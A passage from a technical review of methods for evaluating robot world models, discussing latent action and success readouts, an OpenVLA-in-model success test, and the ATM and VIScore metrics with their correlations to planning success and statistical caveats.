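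They then trained two readouts on latents of real images. One recovers the robot's actions from the change between latents. The other decides from a whole trajectory and its written instruction whether the robot succeeded. For the second, they used SOAR, a set of about 30,500 episodes from the same type of robot with labels for success and failure. Finally, they applied both readouts to predicted latents:

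| Encoder | Action r, real latents | Action r, predicted latents | Success accuracy, real latents | Success accuracy, predicted latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| VA-VAE | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Cosmos | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Web-DINO | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

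The action columns give Pearson correlations for a single step. Each of the three semantic encoders does better than all three reconstruction encoders in every column. The accuracies on predicted latents are less impressive than they look, because one class in SOAR is twice as large as the other. If the test episodes have the same split, always guessing the larger class would be right 67% of the time.

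Neither readout measures an object's position. The action readout can succeed using the arm's motion alone, even if the latent encodes nothing about the objects. The success readout depends on the objects, but it gives only one prediction per trajectory and needs labelled failures as well as successes.

The paper also reports a search on the real recordings. The researchers used CEM to find actions whose predicted latent matched the frame four steps ahead, then compared them with the recorded actions. The errors were 0.42 to 0.52 for the semantic encoders and 0.54 to 0.66 for the others. This tests the predictor and the latent distance together, as planning does, but it also counts different actions that lead to the same outcome as errors.

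The closest substitute for a success rate on a real robot was to let OpenVLA, a trained robot policy, act inside each world model and have two vision-language models judge the generated videos. Over 160 trials per model, the policy succeeded in 34.4% with V-JEPA 2.1, 32.5% with SigLIP 2, 24.4% with Cosmos, 21.2% with Web-DINO, 17.5% with VA-VAE and 16.9% with VAE. This ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by action recovery from predicted latents, which isn't statistically significant for six models. A higher rate also doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate model, because a model could score well by generating successes where the real robot would fail. Comparing these rates with the policy's success rate on the real robot would show whether they reflect accuracy.

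### ATM: testing action probes on real and predicted transitions

Recovering the action from predicted latents can be misleading because the predictor receives the action as an input. The predictor could add a trace of the action along a direction in which the latents of real images never vary. A probe trained on predicted latents could then read the action perfectly, even if the predicted arm and objects moved the wrong way.

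Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, designed a test that exposes such traces. ATM stands for Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix. It uses two descriptions of each recorded step, one with the real next latent and one with the predicted next latent:

x_T = [z_t, z_{t+1}, z_{t+1} − z_t]

x_P = [z_t, ẑ_{t+1}, ẑ_{t+1} − z_t]

The researchers train one small MLP to recover the action from x_T and another to recover it from x_P. They then test each probe on both kinds of transition, which gives four mean squared errors:

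| | Tested on real transitions | Tested on predicted transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on real transitions | D_TT: does the action leave a readable effect in real latents? | D_TP: does the predictor reproduce that effect? |
| Probe trained on predicted transitions | D_PT: does the predictor's pattern also occur in real latents? | D_PP: can the action be read from predictions at all? |

If D_PP is low but D_PT is high, the predictions contain the action in a form that real transitions don't share. The mismatch in the other direction is

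G = (D_TP − D_TT) / D_TT

Nilaksh and colleagues' comparison of real and predicted latents corresponds to the top row of the matrix.

To see how the entries respond to training, Chen and colleagues added an action-recovery loss to LeWM on real transitions, on predicted transitions, or on both. These are the results for OGBench-Cube:

| Added training | D_TT | D_PP | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
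| None | 0.367 | 0.37 | 74% |
| Real transitions | 0.159 | 0.15 | 84% |
| Predicted transitions | 0.338 | 0.11 | 78% |
| Both | 0.154 | 0.09 | 84% |

Training on predicted transitions made actions much easier to read from the predictions but barely changed D_TT, and it improved planning less than training on real transitions. On TwoRoom, however, the version trained this way had the highest success rate of the four (94%, compared with 87% for LeWM), even though its D_PP (0.08) and D_TT (0.79) were far apart. A mismatch between predicted and real transitions therefore doesn't always harm planning.

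The paper's evidence that ATM can order models comes from Cube. Across the candidate models, success had a Spearman correlation of 0.498 with low prediction loss and 0.813 with low D_TT. A combined score,

S = −D_TT − λ|G|

reached 0.824. The extra 0.011 is negligible, since the researchers chose λ using the success rates of the same models. The combined score put 82.8% of 1,865 pairs of models in the right order, and 98.8% of the 841 pairs whose success differed by more than five percentage points.

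The 98.8% accuracy may overstate how well the score distinguishes similar models. Forming 1,865 pairs takes at least 62 models, so each model appears in many pairs. If the pool contains many versions with and without action-recovery training on real transitions, most of the large differences in success would be between these two groups. D_TT would separate the groups easily because the training directly reduces it. Reporting accuracy within each group would show whether the score can also rank similarly trained models.

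ATM needs only images and actions, and takes three to five seconds per model once the latents are computed. But a low D_TT doesn't show that the latents encode the objects, because the arm's movement may be enough to reveal the action.

### VIScore: prediction error, range of outcomes and search errors

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, combine three measurements, each between 0 and 1, into one score:

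VIScore = erf(d_tol / (2√2·σ)) × min(m/τ, 1) × (1 − p)

The first factor, called veracity, compares the model's prediction error with the precision the task requires. σ is the typical latent error after a rollout of five action blocks, and d_tol is the latent distance corresponding to the task's success limit. The error function erf converts their ratio into a number between 0 and 1. The factor is 0.68 if σ is half of d_tol and 0.38 if the two are equal.

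The second factor, influence, measures how many distinguishable outcomes the actions can produce. The researchers add random changes to recorded actions and compute the covariance S of the resulting changes in the predicted final latent. They compare it with the covariance E of the prediction errors:

m = ½ log det(I + E⁻¹S)

The quantity m measures information in nats. A change in outcome adds little to m if it is small compared with the model's errors in the same direction. More information doesn't help once there is enough for the task, so the factor stays at 1 when m is above τ = 82.

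The third factor, sobriety, is an action-ranking test. It takes 64 recorded action sequences and uses the frame each one reached as its goal. For each, a small CEM search of four rounds with 128 candidates looks for a sequence with a better planning score than the recorded one, although none can truly be better. p is the share of cases in which the search finds a better score. These alternatives are harder to reject than random ones because the search tends to find the model's errors. A large enough search would probably beat the recorded sequence in almost every case, so values of p are comparable only if the search is the same.

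For example, if σ is half of d_tol, m is 41, and the search beats 16 of the 64 recorded sequences, the score is 0.68 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.26.

According to the model card for *VIScore*, scoring a model takes about seven seconds and needs no environment, but it does need some true states. To estimate d_tol, Wu and colleagues find pairs of nearby frames whose physical change is within 20% of the success limit and take the median distance between their latents. The data card therefore lists the simulator's state among the files. On a real robot, researchers could instead photograph a scene, move the object by the permitted error and photograph it again, which takes far fewer measurements than labelling every frame.

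Sobriety can be computed without true states, and on its own it did about as well as the full VIScore in several tests. On the 137 checkpoints that the researchers used to set VIScore's constants, sobriety's correlation with success was 0.89, compared with 0.88 for VIScore. On an additional maze task, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.87.

### How well VIScore orders models

The main test used 103 other checkpoints from 33 training runs of LeWM and a variant with a different penalty against collapse. The table gives Spearman correlations with planning success, including two further tests on new methods and a new maze:

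| Measure | Push-T | Reacher | TwoRoom | Three tasks pooled | New methods, pooled | New maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² for the physical state | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| m alone | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| VIScore | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Within a single task, VIScore and m do about equally well, and both do better than the probe. VIScore does better than m when the tasks are pooled, because the same value of m can correspond to very different success rates on different tasks. The size of that advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, since the model card lists pooled correlations of 0.82 for m and 0.90 for VIScore.

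Many of the checkpoints are different stages of the same training run. A measure that simply improved during training would also correlate with success, so these results are weaker evidence about finished models. This applies especially to the maze, where all 20 checkpoints come from two runs.

The score also depends on the planner. For 36 checkpoints and six search methods, the correlation within each task was always positive, with a median of 0.67. The pooled correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.87. It was lowest for a gradient search from a single starting point, which did much worse than CEM on some tasks but not on others.

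OGBench-Cube is missing from the table because the success rates of its checkpoints differed by no more than the noise in a single evaluation. On a separate set of 50 Cube checkpoints, VIScore's correlation with success was −0.29. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to grasping, which either works or doesn't, whereas all three factors change gradually. But the negative correlation could also be due to chance, because the success rates are so hard to tell apart. ATM's good result on Cube doesn't contradict VIScore's poor one, because ATM's models differed more in success. Scoring the same Cube models with both methods would be a fairer comparison.

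### Would the scores work for a new model family?

The available evidence suggests that ATM needs recalibration to compare models from different families. Using the λ they had chosen for LeWM-style models, Chen and colleagues got 68.5% accuracy on pairs of one LeWM-style model and one DINO-WM model. Choosing λ again with both families included raised accuracy to 89.9%, but this choice used the success rates that the score was supposed to predict.

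The new λ also reduced accuracy among DINO-WM models from 70.0% to 32.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. Both figures are based on only 40 pairs, which could come from as few as ten models. Random scores for ten models would typically give an accuracy within about 12 points of 50%, so neither figure is strong evidence. The higher cross-family accuracy may only reflect which family plans better on Cube, and that would not help a developer choose the best of several DINO-WM models.

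Wu and colleagues tested VIScore more strictly by keeping all its constants fixed. They applied it to 23 checkpoints from four methods they hadn't used to develop it, including one with a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The pooled correlation was 0.75. The 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 0.9 if the checkpoints were independent, but most are repeated training runs of the same methods, so the true uncertainty is greater.

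That correlation also mixes three tasks, with only seven or eight checkpoints in each. Part of it may arise because VIScore varies with task difficulty. When Wu and colleagues used the score to predict success rates, the average error was 8.3 points, compared with 11.3 for predicting the same rate every time. This is evidence that VIScore carries some information about new methods, but it doesn't show that the score can be used to pick the best new model for a given task.
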